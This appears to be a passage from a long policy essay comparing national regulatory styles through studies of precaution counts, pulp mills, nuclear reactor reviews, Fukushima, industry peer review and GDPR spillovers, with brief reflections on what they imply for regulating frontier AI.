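The most obvious objection to the study is that it weights every risk equally. Fabry and Garbasso print the scores of the sampled risks, which include snowboarding, rodeo performing, jogging and charcoal-broiled steak as well as air pollution and nuclear weapons tests. Sake scored −0.67 and air pollution −0.33, so the rules on sake moved the average towards the United States twice as far as the rules on air pollution did.

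Many of the entries also overlap. Four concern genetic engineering and have the same score, 0.29. Roller coasters, amusement park rides and amusement parks are separate entries, each scored −0.26. The sample therefore contains fewer than 100 independent pieces of evidence, and the true margin of error is wider than the published statistics imply. Hammitt and colleagues warn of this too, for similar reasons.

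The comparison also depends on what counts as "Europe" or "the United States". The researchers looked for the strictest large jurisdiction on each side, so a rule in Sweden could count for Europe and a rule in California could count for America. This is a reasonable way to find out who acted first, but it compares the leaders on each side and provides little evidence about the typical European country or American state.

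The researchers searched for their lists of risks in English, and 7,758 of the original entries concerned the United States, compared with 1,712 for Europe. European rules from the 1970s were also harder to find than American ones, which may have made the United States look stricter in the early years and so exaggerated the later shift towards Europe. The researchers entered a tie whenever information was missing, which pulled the results towards no difference.

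The two scorers' original marks differed by 0.10 on average, more than twice the average difference between Europe and the United States that they were trying to measure. This shows how much room there was for judgement. When they believed that a European rule existed but could not find its details, one scorer entered a tie and the other gave the point to the United States, with low confidence. Both found a slight shift towards Europe after 1990, which is reassuring. But they disagreed too much for the study to settle whether a shift of 0.06 is real, though it is much better evidence against a large shift.

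A deeper problem is that Hammitt and colleagues recorded when a government enacted a rule and how strict it was, but not whether it was enforced or obeyed. Vogel's 1986 work suggests that this could matter a great deal. *Why Is the River Rhine Cleaner than the Great Lakes* finds that factories released more toxic waste into the Great Lakes than into the Rhine, although the laws around the Great Lakes were stricter. Companies along the Rhine had voluntarily invested so much that they exceeded what American law required of companies on the Great Lakes. The article attributes this to more consensual environmental politics in the Rhine valley. If that is right, national styles can affect how clean a river is even when they do not predict how strict the law is, and a count of rules would miss that effect.

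### The exchange of 2013

*The Reality of Precaution*, the book that Fabry and Garbasso summarise, combines the count with detailed case studies. Wiener, Hammitt and two European colleagues published it in 2011, and Vogel's book followed in 2012. In 2013 the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* published reviews of both books, with replies from each side.

According to Wiener and colleagues, Vogel argued in *A more Sophisticated Understanding of the Politics of Precaution* (2013) that the two books disagreed mainly because they examined different cases. Vogel had limited the argument to important health, safety and environmental risks that businesses cause, which leaves out terrorism and, in Vogel's view, infected blood. Wiener and colleagues replied that hospitals and blood banks are businesses too, and that many risks have mixed causes. They also roughly counted the risks in their sample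 that businesses cause directly or indirectly, and found at least 80, including all five reversals. Counting only these risks raised the share that fitted Vogel's pattern from 5% to only 6%.

Wiener and colleagues were less successful in answering Vogel's suggestion that the shift towards Europe would look larger if grave risks counted for more than trivial ones. They called this highly implausible, because the 5% or 6% of risks that moved towards Europe would have to be many times more important than all the others. But that percentage is a net figure. In their sample, 21 risks moved towards Europe and 14 moved towards the United States, so the two groups largely cancelled out. They calculated a net shift of 0.11 towards Europe, on a scale where a complete reversal on every risk would be 2. That shift would grow to 0.44 if each of the 21 counted three times as much as any other risk, but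 it would become a shift of 0.15 towards the United States if each of the 14 did instead.

How each risk is weighted therefore matters more than Wiener and colleagues allow, though weighting does not necessarily favour Vogel. Tobacco and fine soot are arguably the deadliest risks in either book, and American rules on both were more precautionary than European ones after 1990. On climate change, European rules were more precautionary. The question will stay open until someone weights the whole sample by the harm each risk does.

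Despite the tone of the exchange, the two books nearly always agree on the risks they both cover. Both find that Europe has been more cautious than the United States since 1990 about beef hormones, genetically modified food, industrial chemicals and climate change, and that European and American policies converged on the approval of new drugs. The exception is mad cow disease, on which Wiener and colleagues rate American policy as more cautious and Vogel does not.

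They also agreed that fixed national cultures of risk do not explain the record. Vogel reached this conclusion because the two sides had changed places, and "a variable cannot be explained by a constant". Wiener and colleagues reached it because strictness varied so much between risks within the same country. This was a considerable change of mind for Vogel, whose 1986 book had explained regulation partly by the lasting attitudes of British and American businessmen.

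They still disagreed about what does explain it. Wiener and colleagues doubted that different criteria for making rules could account for a swap in 1990. At least a decade earlier, American presidents had required agencies to assess the costs and benefits of new rules, and the EU introduced similar assessments from 2001. If such assessments hold regulators back, they should have slowed the Americans before 1990 and the Europeans afterwards, which is roughly the reverse of what Vogel describes. Wiener and colleagues instead sought the explanation in particular crises and in the officials and institutions that happened to deal with each one.

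In *The History of Precaution*, a review of both books, Morag-Levine (2014) objects that the two camps dismissed culture too quickly. They measured caution by how early and how strictly a government acted, but many of the transatlantic disputes were about whether officials may act at all before the science is settled, and who has the final say. In the common-law tradition, which the United States inherited from England, judges have long decided whether a danger is serious enough to justify interfering with someone's business. The continental European tradition leaves more of that decision to administrators. Such a difference could last for two centuries even as the rules on both sides became stricter or looser.

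This is a good objection to the claim that the count rules out any influence of culture. It also fits the crop dispute, where culture predicted the form of a decision better than its strictness. But it does not make the labels useful for predicting how strict a government will be. Britain also needs a separate explanation, because it shares the common law with the United States but has regulated many risks quite differently.

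### Comparing AI rules without the same mistake

A comparison of AI regulation that starts from the EU's AI Act has the same selection problem. The Act is prominent because it is unusually broad, so asking which other governments have something like it uses the measure on which Europe is most likely to rank first. A comparison that started from rules on politically unwelcome output would probably put China first. Neither ranking would show which government is more cautious about AI in general, just as neither beef hormones nor blood donation could show whether Europe or America is more cautious overall.

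A fairer comparison would start by listing dangers from sources in Chinese, English and the other main European languages, before looking at any laws. Researchers would then score each government on each danger, scoring the text of a rule separately from its enforcement. They would also have to report separately the dangers that no government has a rule for, to avoid the counting problem that Holzinger found in early environmental policy.

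A simple random draw would be a poor choice for AI, however, because help with building a biological weapon might be one entry among hundreds but could matter more than most of the others together. Hammitt and colleagues mention that future researchers could draw separately from different categories of risk. For AI, the categories could be levels of severity, so that the sample always includes the most serious dangers. Fixing the levels in advance would prevent anyone from adjusting the weight of those dangers after seeing which country the results favour.

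## The view that industry and company matter more than country, and the evidence from nuclear plants and factories

In the late 1990s, one pulp mill in Washington State discharged almost four times as much organic waste into the water each day as another, although both were subject to the same laws and agencies. People who think industry and company matter more than country point to differences like this one. They argue that a company's safety practices depend mainly on its technology, the professional standards of its engineers, the neighbours and customers it has to satisfy, and the attitudes of its managers. If they are right, AI developers that train similar models and hire from the same pool of researchers will do broadly similar safety work wherever they are based, and the remaining differences will depend on the company rather than the country.

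Political scientists were already arguing about this in the 1980s. Freeman (1985), in *National Styles and Policy Sectors*, described two camps. One held that each country's policymakers develop lasting methods for handling public issues. The other held that the issue shapes the politics around it, so two countries' pension policies might have more in common than one country's pension and pollution policies. Freeman wanted to combine the two views by studying the same sector in several countries, to see how much the sector explained and how much was left for national differences to explain.

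Sectors within the United States differ even in how readily they sue their regulators, something American companies in general have a reputation for doing. In *Why Do Some U.S. Industries Sue Their Regulator Routinely*, Parrillo (2025) asks why only some industries behave this way.

### Fourteen pulp mills

In *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance*, Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton (2003) compared fourteen mills in British Columbia, Washington, Georgia, New Zealand and Australia. They chose mills that used the same production technology, so that differences in equipment would not hide the effects of other factors. They collected discharge figures for 1998 and 1999 and interviewed managers at every site. The research also became a book, *Shades of Green*.

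American regulators punish polluters more readily than Canadian or New Zealand ones do, but the American mills were not the cleanest, which suggests that readiness to punish was not decisive. The table lists the twelve mills with comparable figures. Its last column shows the result of the calculation used earlier in the invented example of three countries, with each state or province treated as a separate jurisdiction.

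| Discharge, kg per day | British Columbia | Washington | Georgia | New Zealand | Share of variation between jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic waste (as oxygen demand) | 993; 1,000; 2,302; 2,549 | 1,271; 1,996; 3,848; 4,726 | 2,367; 4,663 | 1,600; 4,917 | 26% |
| Suspended solids | 2,349; 2,484; 3,525; 4,282 | 3,147; 3,487; 5,846; 7,212 | 3,637; 7,178 | 7,900; 8,070 | 61% |

If twelve mills were assigned at random to groups of these sizes, about 27% of the variation would fall between the groups on average, so the figure for organic waste is not evidence of a national effect. But both New Zealand mills discharged a lot of suspended solids, and the gap between New Zealand and British Columbia on that measure is statistically significant. Kagan and his co-authors conclude that there was more variation within jurisdictions than across them, which is true of organic waste but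 not of suspended solids.

Management style predicted pollution better than jurisdiction did. Before analysing the discharges, the researchers sorted the mills by how actively managers looked for environmental problems, how they responded to outsiders, and how firmly they had built precautions into daily routines. The best group, the "true believers", averaged 1,288 kg of organic waste a day, and the averages rose through the two middle groups to 4,726 kg at the single "reluctant complier". Organic waste had a correlation of 0.76 with management style but only 0.46 with the legal limit in each mill's permit. The second correlation could easily be chance with nine mills. On average, those mills discharged 38% of what their permits allowed.

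Local pressure may explain such attitudes, judging by the two Washington mills. The cleaner one stands on the waterfront of a fairly large city, in view of office workers and several environmental groups, and its environmental manager met the groups two or three times a month. The dirtier one is the main employer in a small company town. Kagan and colleagues call this kind of pressure a "social licence". They could not measure it, however. The better-managed mills also tended to belong to companies that had been more profitable in the early 1990s, and fourteen mills are too few to separate the effects of management and profitability.

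The study also shows that law matters. Managers made their most expensive investments in response to actual or expected regulation, and British Columbia's mills cut their organic waste per ton of pulp by 91% between 1990 and 1999. Law explains much of the improvement that all the mills shared, while management and local pressure help explain why some improved more than others. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan later found a similar gap between law and company practice in corporate privacy.

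The timing of the law also produced a misleading national difference. The United States required its mills to install a second stage of wastewater treatment in the 1970s, while Canada did not require it of coastal mills until the 1990s. By 1999 the Canadian mills therefore had newer equipment and, on average, lower discharges. Anyone comparing the two countries that year might have credited Canadian culture for lower discharges that resulted from the later requirement.

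### The same company under different rules

Another way to separate the effects of company and country is to compare one company's operations in different countries. Kagan and Axelrad, in *Regulatory Encounters* (2000), collected ten case studies of large multinationals that did the same kind of business in the United States and at least one other rich democracy. The researchers interviewed company staff and, in many cases, read the companies' permits and correspondence with regulators.

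The paperwork differed greatly between countries. One chemical company found solvents leaking from old tanks at sites in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. British officials approved its investigation and clean-up plans in little more than a year, and Dutch officials took just over five years. The process took eleven and fifteen years at two American sites, where the company estimated that extra studies and negotiations had cost it $8 million to $10 million. The researchers were convinced by the company's argument that this extra work had not protected anyone. The clean-up also started later at the American sites.

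Protection usually differed much less between countries than enforcement and permitting did. A metals company paid heavy fines over waste handling at its American plant and none at its Japanese one, yet staff who knew both said the plants used the same practices but the Japanese plant carried them out more carefully. Ford waited five and seventeen months for permits at two German paint shops and over four years at two American ones, and installed similar pollution controls in both countries, though the American permits were slightly stricter. There were other exceptions, as American law required a thicker lining under new landfills than British law did, and European officials examined the manufacture of a genetically engineered medicine more closely than the US Food and Drug Administration did.

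This fits what happened with modified crops, where culture predicted the form of a decision better than its strictness. It also gives Freeman's sector camp some support, because the adversarial American style largely disappeared in the regulation of new chemicals and genetically engineered medicines. In each field, a single expert office in Washington made the decisions, instead of a mix of federal, state and local agencies.

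These companies were not typical, because they were large, visible and willing to be studied. Such companies have a strong interest in being known for obeying the law. A pollution consultant told the researchers in 1996 that probably three-quarters of big American firms required their foreign subsidiaries to match the environmental performance of their American plants. If so, American rules may also have protected people in other countries, and the case studies cannot rule out that similar results at home and abroad were partly an effect of American law.

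### Nuclear power as a national project

Nuclear power is a harder test, because each side has good reason to expect it to support its view. Reactor engineers work with the same physics and a few basic designs, and they belong to an international profession. But governments have treated reactors as national projects, tied to weapons, energy independence and prestige.

In *Containing the Atom* (2009), Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim compared the United States with South Korea and argued that the nation matters. They introduced the idea of a sociotechnical imaginary, roughly a country's shared picture of the future it expects a technology to bring about. American officials mainly promised that the state, as a responsible regulator, would contain a technology that might run out of control. South Korean officials presented nuclear power as a means of national development. Jasanoff and Kim use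 this difference to explain why the two countries responded differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986. South Korea went on building reactors, while American utilities had almost stopped ordering them.

That is good evidence that national purposes affect whether a country builds reactors and how its citizens argue about them, but much weaker evidence about how safely operators run them. South Korea based its standard reactor on an American design, so the two countries have closely related reactors despite their very different national visions.

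### One reactor and its regulators

The EPR, a large pressurised water reactor from the French company Areva, comes close to a natural experiment because regulators in Finland, France, Britain and the United States all reviewed it in the same period. Many of them compared their reviews through the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP). According to MDEP's *Common Positions on the EPR Instrumentation and Controls Design* (2020), they at first thought they were reviewing a standard design, but found that Areva and its customers had presented a somewhat different control system in each country.

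The French, British and Finnish regulators nevertheless found the same fault in the EPR reactor's original design. A reactor has control systems for normal running and safety systems that take over when something goes wrong, and a failure in the control systems must not disable the safety systems. In ASN's *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (2009), the regulators announced that the design broke this rule because the two kinds of system were too closely connected. According to World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems*, the Finns first asked about the problem in December 2008, the British called it serious in April 2009, and the French raised it that October.

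ONR (2024), a report by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, explains that the control and safety systems proposed for Britain all ran on software, and that one company had originally developed both of the technologies involved. The same hidden bug might therefore disable a system and its backup together.

The regulators accepted different remedies, which MDEP (2017) sets side by side.

| | Finland (Olkiluoto 3) | France (Flamanville 3) | Britain (Hinkley Point C) |
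|---|---|---|---|
| Backup for a total loss of the computerised systems | Yes, for the more frequent faults, using programmable logic devices | No, but a backup covers loss of the ordinary control system | Yes, for the more frequent faults, using analogue electronics |
| Link between the reactor protection system and the ordinary controls | One-way | Two-way, with a check on commands | One-way |
| Controls for a severe accident | One system, independent of the others | Two subsystems, on the same platforms as other controls | Two subsystems, on the same platforms as other controls |

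The American version also had a backup that did not rely on computers, but the United States suspended its review and no American utility built an EPR.

National culture explains only part of this table. MDEP attributes the differences to extra demands by some regulators, different rules for classifying equipment, when each project began and the designers' choices. The effect of timing is clearest in France. Flamanville was further along than Hinkley Point when the regulators made their joint statement, so its engineers duplicated some safety functions across the two existing systems instead of adding a third. British practice was to settle such questions before construction, which left more room for a redesign.

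It is also unclear which version is safest. ONR values a hardwired backup partly because hackers cannot reach it through software. In their MDEP common position, the regulators warn that most faults affecting several safety systems at once come from mistakes in maintenance and calibration, so an additional system does not always make a plant safer.

### Comparing the safety of reactors

Some differences between the EPRs would matter in an accident. Heat leaves the reactor through thin tubes in the steam generators, and a burst tube lets radioactive water into the clean side of the plant. In the analyses MDEP compared, the Finnish reactor shuts itself down about fifteen seconds after a single tube bursts and seals off the damaged steam generator within ten minutes. In the French and British analyses, the instruments also detect the leak after fifteen seconds, but operators shut down the reactor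 and seal off the generator by hand, which takes about an hour.

One might expect Finland to have the lowest calculated risk, but it does not.

| After one burst tube | France | Finland | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed bursts per 1,000 reactor-years | 0.98 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Chance that a burst leads to core damage | 11.3 in a million | 3.7 in a million | 7.4 in a million |
| Core damage per billion reactor-years | 11 | 22 | 26 |

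Each number in the last row is the product of the two above it, adjusted for the units. In the Finnish calculation, a burst tube is about a third as likely to damage the core as in the French one. But the Finnish analysts assumed that tubes burst six times as often, so their total risk is twice as high. A ranking based on the last row would favor the more optimistic assumption. MDEP also warns that the studies came from different stages of design, and that the results are hard to compare without knowing the definitions behind them.

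Records of real operation avoid this problem but have others. The industry's usual measure is the number of unplanned automatic shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation (a little under a year). In the 1990s Japanese reactors shut down unexpectedly far less often than American or French ones. That was a real achievement in day-to-day operation, but it didn't show how well a Japanese plant would cope with a large tsunami.

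Even the cost of national differences is hard to establish. In January 2024 the EDF subsidiary building Hinkley Point C announced that it had made 7,000 design changes to meet British regulations, adding 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. ONR, the British regulator, replied that it could not identify the 7,000 changes. It counted 82 that the companies had proposed during its review of the generic design and before it licensed the site, and estimated that changes agreed in that review had added less than 5% to the concrete and steel. Both ONR and EDF had an interest in avoiding blame for an expensive project. The World Nuclear Association, which represents the industry, agrees with the builders' general point that different national interpretations of the same safety objectives hinder standard designs.

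A demand from one country's regulator sometimes spreads to other countries. Areva and EDF proposed fibrous insulation around the main reactor components, and ONR, the British regulator, worried that loose fibres might clog the cooling system after a leak. Sizewell B, an existing British plant, used metal foil instead. Hinkley Point's builders eventually switched to metal for most of the plant, and EDF has adopted a similar solution in the EPR2, the design it proposes to build next in France.

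### A disaster "made in Japan"

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut the power to its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. The best-known cultural explanation of a nuclear accident came the following year from Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who had access to the evidence as chair of the Japanese parliament's inquiry. In the English version of the inquiry's report, he called the disaster "made in Japan" and blamed habits such as reflexive obedience and reluctance to question authority.

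Gerald Curtis, a political scientist at Columbia University who specialises in Japan, objected in the *Financial Times* that if culture explains what people did, nobody has to take responsibility for it. Other critics noticed that the remark about culture was missing from the Japanese version. The inquiry's own findings also suggest a more specific cause than national character. It described collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), and the regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Regulators in other countries have also grown too close to the industries they oversee, and a government can separate regulation from promotion without changing its people's attitude to authority.

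A comparison within Japan is stronger evidence against the cultural explanation. Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant was closer to the epicentre than TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi and faced a tsunami about 13 metres high. Tohoku had built the plant almost 15 metres above sea level, and it shut down safely. TEPCO had built the main reactor buildings at Fukushima Daiichi at about 10 metres. The two companies had the same national culture and the same regulator. The contrast is not a pure test of management, because the coast near Onagawa had a better-known history of great tsunamis. But it does show that Japanese culture did not force a company to build too low.

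### How reactor operators watch one another

American utilities learned from Three Mile Island that one company's mistake could threaten them all. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor came from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at low power and they noticed in time. Eighteen months later the operators at Three Mile Island, who had received no effective warning, made much the same mistake at nearly full power, and about half the core melted.

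The utilities responded in 1979 by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how it works. Teams that include staff from other utilities spend about two weeks at a plant, watch people work and compare what they see with the best practice elsewhere. INPO then grades the plant and presents the results at a meeting of the utilities' chief executives, so a bad grade embarrasses a manager in front of the people whose opinion matters most. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

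INPO also collects reports of incidents, including minor ones. Its analysts look for patterns and tell every plant with similar equipment what to check. Companies report candidly partly because INPO keeps the details from the public, and partly because each needs the others to be candid too.

Utilities cooperated like this because they were, in the words of Rees's title, "hostages of each other." A serious accident at any American plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, so a well-run utility had a financial reason to care about a badly run one. Most utilities at the time also held local monopolies, so they had little to lose by teaching each other.

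But peer pressure had limits. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to make lasting changes. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a severe letter to the company's leaders, and the top executives left. American plants became much more reliable after 1979, but the NRC tightened its rules in the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

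After Chernobyl, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in 1989. It extended peer reviews and incident reports to nearly every commercial reactor, which is the best evidence that a profession can build common practices across very different political systems. But WANO is not backed by an international regulator that can shut down a plant. TEPCO had been a member for more than twenty years before the Fukushima accident. Afterwards, WANO made its reviews more frequent and extended them to cover plant design and emergency preparedness.

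### Which of these conditions AI shares

Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in having few operators. Only a dozen companies have recent safety frameworks, few enough that their representatives could meet in one room. The resemblance is weaker for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one becomes an operator, and peer review could not cover them all.

Leading models also share much of their design, so a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may well work on another's. That makes shared incident reports valuable in the way a warning from Davis-Besse would have been. But a report of how someone broke a model's safeguards can help the next attacker, while a report of a stuck valve doesn't help anyone sabotage a reactor from a distance. AI developers also change their systems every few months, so a warning about a model may be out of date much sooner than one about a valve.

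AI developers mostly lack agreed safety indicators. Reactor operators everywhere can count automatic shutdowns the same way, but an attack success rate depends on the test and even on the software around the model, as Bisconti and colleagues found with OpenAI's model. Without a common measure, a body like INPO would struggle to grade developers in a way they accepted.

A shared reputation is the condition that AI developers are least certain to meet. After Fukushima, Germany closed eight reactors that had suffered no accident, so every operator could see that another company's accident might shut down its own plants. A disaster involving one company's AI model might likewise bring strict rules for all developers, giving each a stake in the others' safety. But a smaller failure might only send that company's customers to a competitor, because AI developers, unlike the American utilities of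 1979, compete for the same customers around the world.

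## The view that markets make practice alike, and the evidence from data protection

In spring 2018 Google and Facebook rewrote their privacy policies to comply with the EU's new General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They applied the new policies to users everywhere, including Americans whom the law did not cover. Amazon changed the policies on its European websites three days before the law took effect but did not change its American policy. People who think markets make practice alike expect most companies to behave like Google and Facebook, because one worldwide standard is often cheaper than several. If they are right, the rules of the strictest large market will determine much of AI developers' safety practice everywhere, and where a developer has its headquarters will matter little.

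### How one market's rules can spread

Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2012), the best-known account of this process, argued that the EU can set standards for much of the world on its own. Governments usually spread their rules by negotiating agreements or threatening sanctions, but Columbia Law School's article about Bradford's work, also titled *The Brussels Effect*, explains that EU rules spread through the market instead. A company that wants European customers has to follow European rules for them, then decide whether to run a separate, laxer operation for everyone else. The Brussels effect is de facto when companies apply the European rules worldwide, and de jure when other governments copy the rules into their own law.

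Bradford names five conditions.

1. Market size: the market is too valuable for foreign companies to give up.
2. Regulatory capacity: the government has the staff, expertise and penalties to make companies comply.
3. Strict rules: the government wants tougher standards than other countries have.
4. Targets that cannot move away: the rules protect consumers, who stay where they are, rather than regulating capital, which can leave.
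5. Products that companies cannot split by market: making one version for Europe and another for everyone else is impossible or too expensive.

A foreign company obeys EU rules in Europe because of the size of the market, the EU's regulatory capacity, the strictness of its rules and the fact that consumers can't easily move elsewhere. Only the difficulty of making separate versions of a product for different markets explains why the company would also apply those rules to its American customers.

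Suppose strict treatment costs a company €1 a year for each customer outside Europe, and running two separate systems costs €5 million a year. A single strict standard is cheaper for a company with 2 million customers outside Europe, at €2 million, but a company with 20 million would spend €20 million on it and could save money by running two systems. If cost is the reason for worldwide standards, large companies should be more likely than small ones to treat Europeans and Americans differently.

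The California effect is an older idea, from David Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995). According to Frankenreiter's *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022), Vogel argued that companies that already had to meet a strict standard in one place had a reason to lobby for similar rules elsewhere, which would impose the same costs on local competitors there. Writers often describe the California effect instead as the cost argument above: California set strict limits on car exhaust, and carmakers found it cheaper to build one clean car for the whole country.

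In a race to the bottom, governments loosen their rules to attract or keep investment. American legal scholars have argued since the 1970s about whether competition among states to register companies has weakened shareholder protection or made the law more efficient. Congress passed several environmental statutes partly because it feared that states would compete by loosening their own rules.

| Theory | Source of the pressure | What should have followed the GDPR |
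|---|---|---|
| De facto Brussels effect | The cost of running two systems | Companies give Americans the same protection as Europeans |
| California effect | Lobbying by companies that already meet the strict standard | Other governments pass similar laws, with business support |
| Race to the bottom | Companies and investors that can move | Business shifts to lax countries, and governments loosen their rules |

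### The reach of the GDPR

The GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018. It lets people in the EU see, correct and delete the data that companies hold about them, and it requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using that data. According to *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022), the maximum fine rose from €12,000–€600,000, depending on the country, to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

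The law covers companies in the EU wherever their users are, and foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. It leaves out only foreign websites' treatment of users outside the EU, so researchers can look there for a de facto Brussels effect.

### What companies promised

Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 popular websites weekly from November 2017 to October 2019. Coders checked the April and October 2018 policies of 246 of these sites against nine GDPR requirements, such as telling users that they can have their data erased. On average, the European sites met 1.57 of the nine requirements in April and 6.13 in October. The American sites met an average of 2.98 for their European users in October, but only 1.23 for their American users.

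Of the 150 American sites in this group, 58 promised more to Europeans than to Americans. Only ten met more than half of the requirements for Americans. There was some spillover, since 44 sites improved their promises to Americans after April, though ten weakened them.

Companies separated European users from American users in several ways. WhatsApp posted a new policy for German users but left its American policy unchanged from August 2016 to January 2020, although its owner, Facebook, is a standard example of a company with one worldwide policy. Pinterest showed Americans a policy that listed the new rights and reserved them for users in Europe. In April 2018 Airbnb told all its users that they could ask it to erase their data, but by January 2019 it offered this only "in certain jurisdictions".

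Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024) seem to have found the opposite in *Filling the Void*. 75% of the firms in their sample used the same privacy policy for their American and European websites. *Catching Spills*, NYU Law's interview with the two researchers, puts the sample at 177 firms. The two studies can be reconciled, because a shared document can still grant unequal rights, as Pinterest's did. Davis says in the interview that many American policies still fall short of the GDPR, and that compliance is imperfect even in the EU.

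Companies can vary what they tell users by region, as well as what rights they give them. Brackin (2026), in *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier*, examined the policies of 123 large companies and found that 77 seemed to disclose some practices clearly only in a regional section, such as one headed "California Residents". An American outside California might skip that section and never learn that the company sells its users' data. The number fell to 54 when Brackin counted only categories that earlier researchers had validated. Brackin chose the companies by hand and did not test whether readers skip these sections, so the figures show that the pattern exists but not how common or harmful it is.

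The studies disagree about why some companies extend European rights to everyone. Frankenreiter looked at 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies and found that those with more visitors were more likely to treat Americans and Europeans alike, the reverse of what the cost argument implies. The share of visitors from the EU made no clear difference. Dating and adult sites were especially likely to offer everyone the same rights, probably because their customers care a lot about privacy.

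This result counts against the cost argument but does not refute it. Frankenreiter assumes in the test that much of the cost of separating users is fixed, but a company like Google, whose many products share data, might find separation much harder than a small shop would. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis consider their own findings consistent with the cost argument. They found no support for the idea that companies extend GDPR terms to Americans because they fear being fined if a European falls under the wrong policy.

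Their strongest predictor was whether a firm had a physical presence in the EU. They suggest that lawyers and compliance staff in the European office persuade their American colleagues to take the GDPR seriously. If so, the rules spread partly through a profession, much as safety practices spread among nuclear operators.

### What websites did with the data

What a company does may differ from what its privacy policy promises. Facebook announced in April 2018 that it would use facial recognition only for people who turned the feature on. According to a US government complaint that Frankenreiter cites, Europeans did have to turn it on, but it was already on for many Americans. The complaint was part of a case that Facebook settled for $5 billion in 2019.

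Peukert and colleagues measured behaviour directly by counting the outside domains that 110,706 websites contacted between May 2017 and November 2018. When someone opens a web page, it usually contacts other companies' servers, for example to load advertisements or count visitors, and each contact can pass on personal data. The researchers estimated how far the number of domains dropped when the GDPR took effect. They also counted the domains that responded with a cookie, a small file that lets a company recognise the same device later.

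| Website and its audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in outside domains | Change in outside domains with cookies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU website, EU audience | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU website, audience elsewhere | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Foreign website, EU audience | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Foreign website, audience elsewhere | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The drop on foreign websites with foreign audiences is the best evidence for a de facto Brussels effect in how companies handle data, but it is tiny. These sites contacted about fifteen outside domains on average, so a fall of 2.2% is about a third of one domain. This may be an overestimate, because the researchers inferred each site's audience from its web address, language and traffic rankings, and some sites in this group probably had European visitors.

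The effect did not last either. By November 2018 the foreign sites with foreign audiences were contacting far more outside domains than before the GDPR. Their cookie use also returned to its earlier level, while cookie use on the sites the law covered stayed lower. Cookie use fell in all four groups after October, but Apple and Mozilla had just released browsers that blocked many cookies, so the GDPR was probably not the cause.

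Peukert and colleagues found that less popular websites accounted for most of the reduction, while Frankenreiter found that the busiest sites were the most likely to promise everyone the same rights. The studies measured different things, sites' behaviour and their promises, but the contrast is a good reason not to treat a privacy policy as evidence of what a company does.

*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2020) followed more than 27,000 top websites and found that the sites used 15% fewer outside vendors for European users a week after the GDPR took effect. The team scanned the sites through a connection in France to see what a European visitor would get, according to Johnson's review of the field, *Economic research on privacy regulation* (2023). Foreign sites with few European users made deeper cuts than sites that mainly served Europeans.

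This counts against the view that companies from a "precautionary" continent will be the most careful. Johnson attributes it to the design of the fines. If two companies each earn €1 billion a year, one entirely in Europe and the other only 2% there, both face a maximum fine of €40 million. That is 4% of the first company's European revenue but twice the second's, so the second has much less to gain from taking risks with Europeans' data.

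These cuts faded within months too. Johnson names weak enforcement as one possible reason, since regulators had complained about the online advertising industry but did not fine it until the end of 2020. For a while the cuts also made websites more alike. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, the published version of the 2020 study, reports that sites were more likely to keep their biggest vendors, and that a week after the law took effect the market for these services was 17% more concentrated. The overall increase had disappeared by the end of 2018, and only the market for advertising vendors stayed more concentrated. Peukert and colleagues found that Google gained the most market share.

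Studies of data storage and apps suggest that the GDPR had a much larger effect inside Europe than outside it. Johnson reports that in the law's second year, European firms on Microsoft's cloud service stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing relative to American firms. In Google's app store, fewer new apps appeared and more existing ones closed after the law took effect, while closures among American app start-ups rose only slightly.

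### Privacy officers in five countries

For *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed corporate privacy officers, who turn privacy law into company practice, in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and Britain. The interviews took place before the GDPR existed. American companies were then subject to a patchwork of laws for particular sectors and to a consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission, with a vague power to punish "unfair or deceptive" practices. German companies had to follow a detailed law on nearly all uses of personal data.

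The German and American companies had similar practices despite their countries' opposite laws. In both countries, the privacy officer tended to be a senior figure who advised on strategy and had colleagues throughout the business to raise privacy problems while a product was still being designed. French and Spanish privacy officers more often had a narrower legal job, largely registering databases and meeting the regulator's formal requirements. British companies fell in between.

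Bamberger and Mulligan explain the resemblance by how responsibility was divided between regulators and companies. In each country, companies had to work out for themselves what good practice was, while outsiders watched how they did it. American companies could not rely on a checklist, because the Federal Trade Commission judged them partly by consumers' expectations, which changed. They needed someone senior to anticipate problems. Laws requiring companies to report data breaches added to the pressure, as did journalists, campaigners and a growing professional association. German law required many companies to appoint an internal data protection officer with protected independence, and works councils, which represent employees, had a say over systems that could monitor staff.

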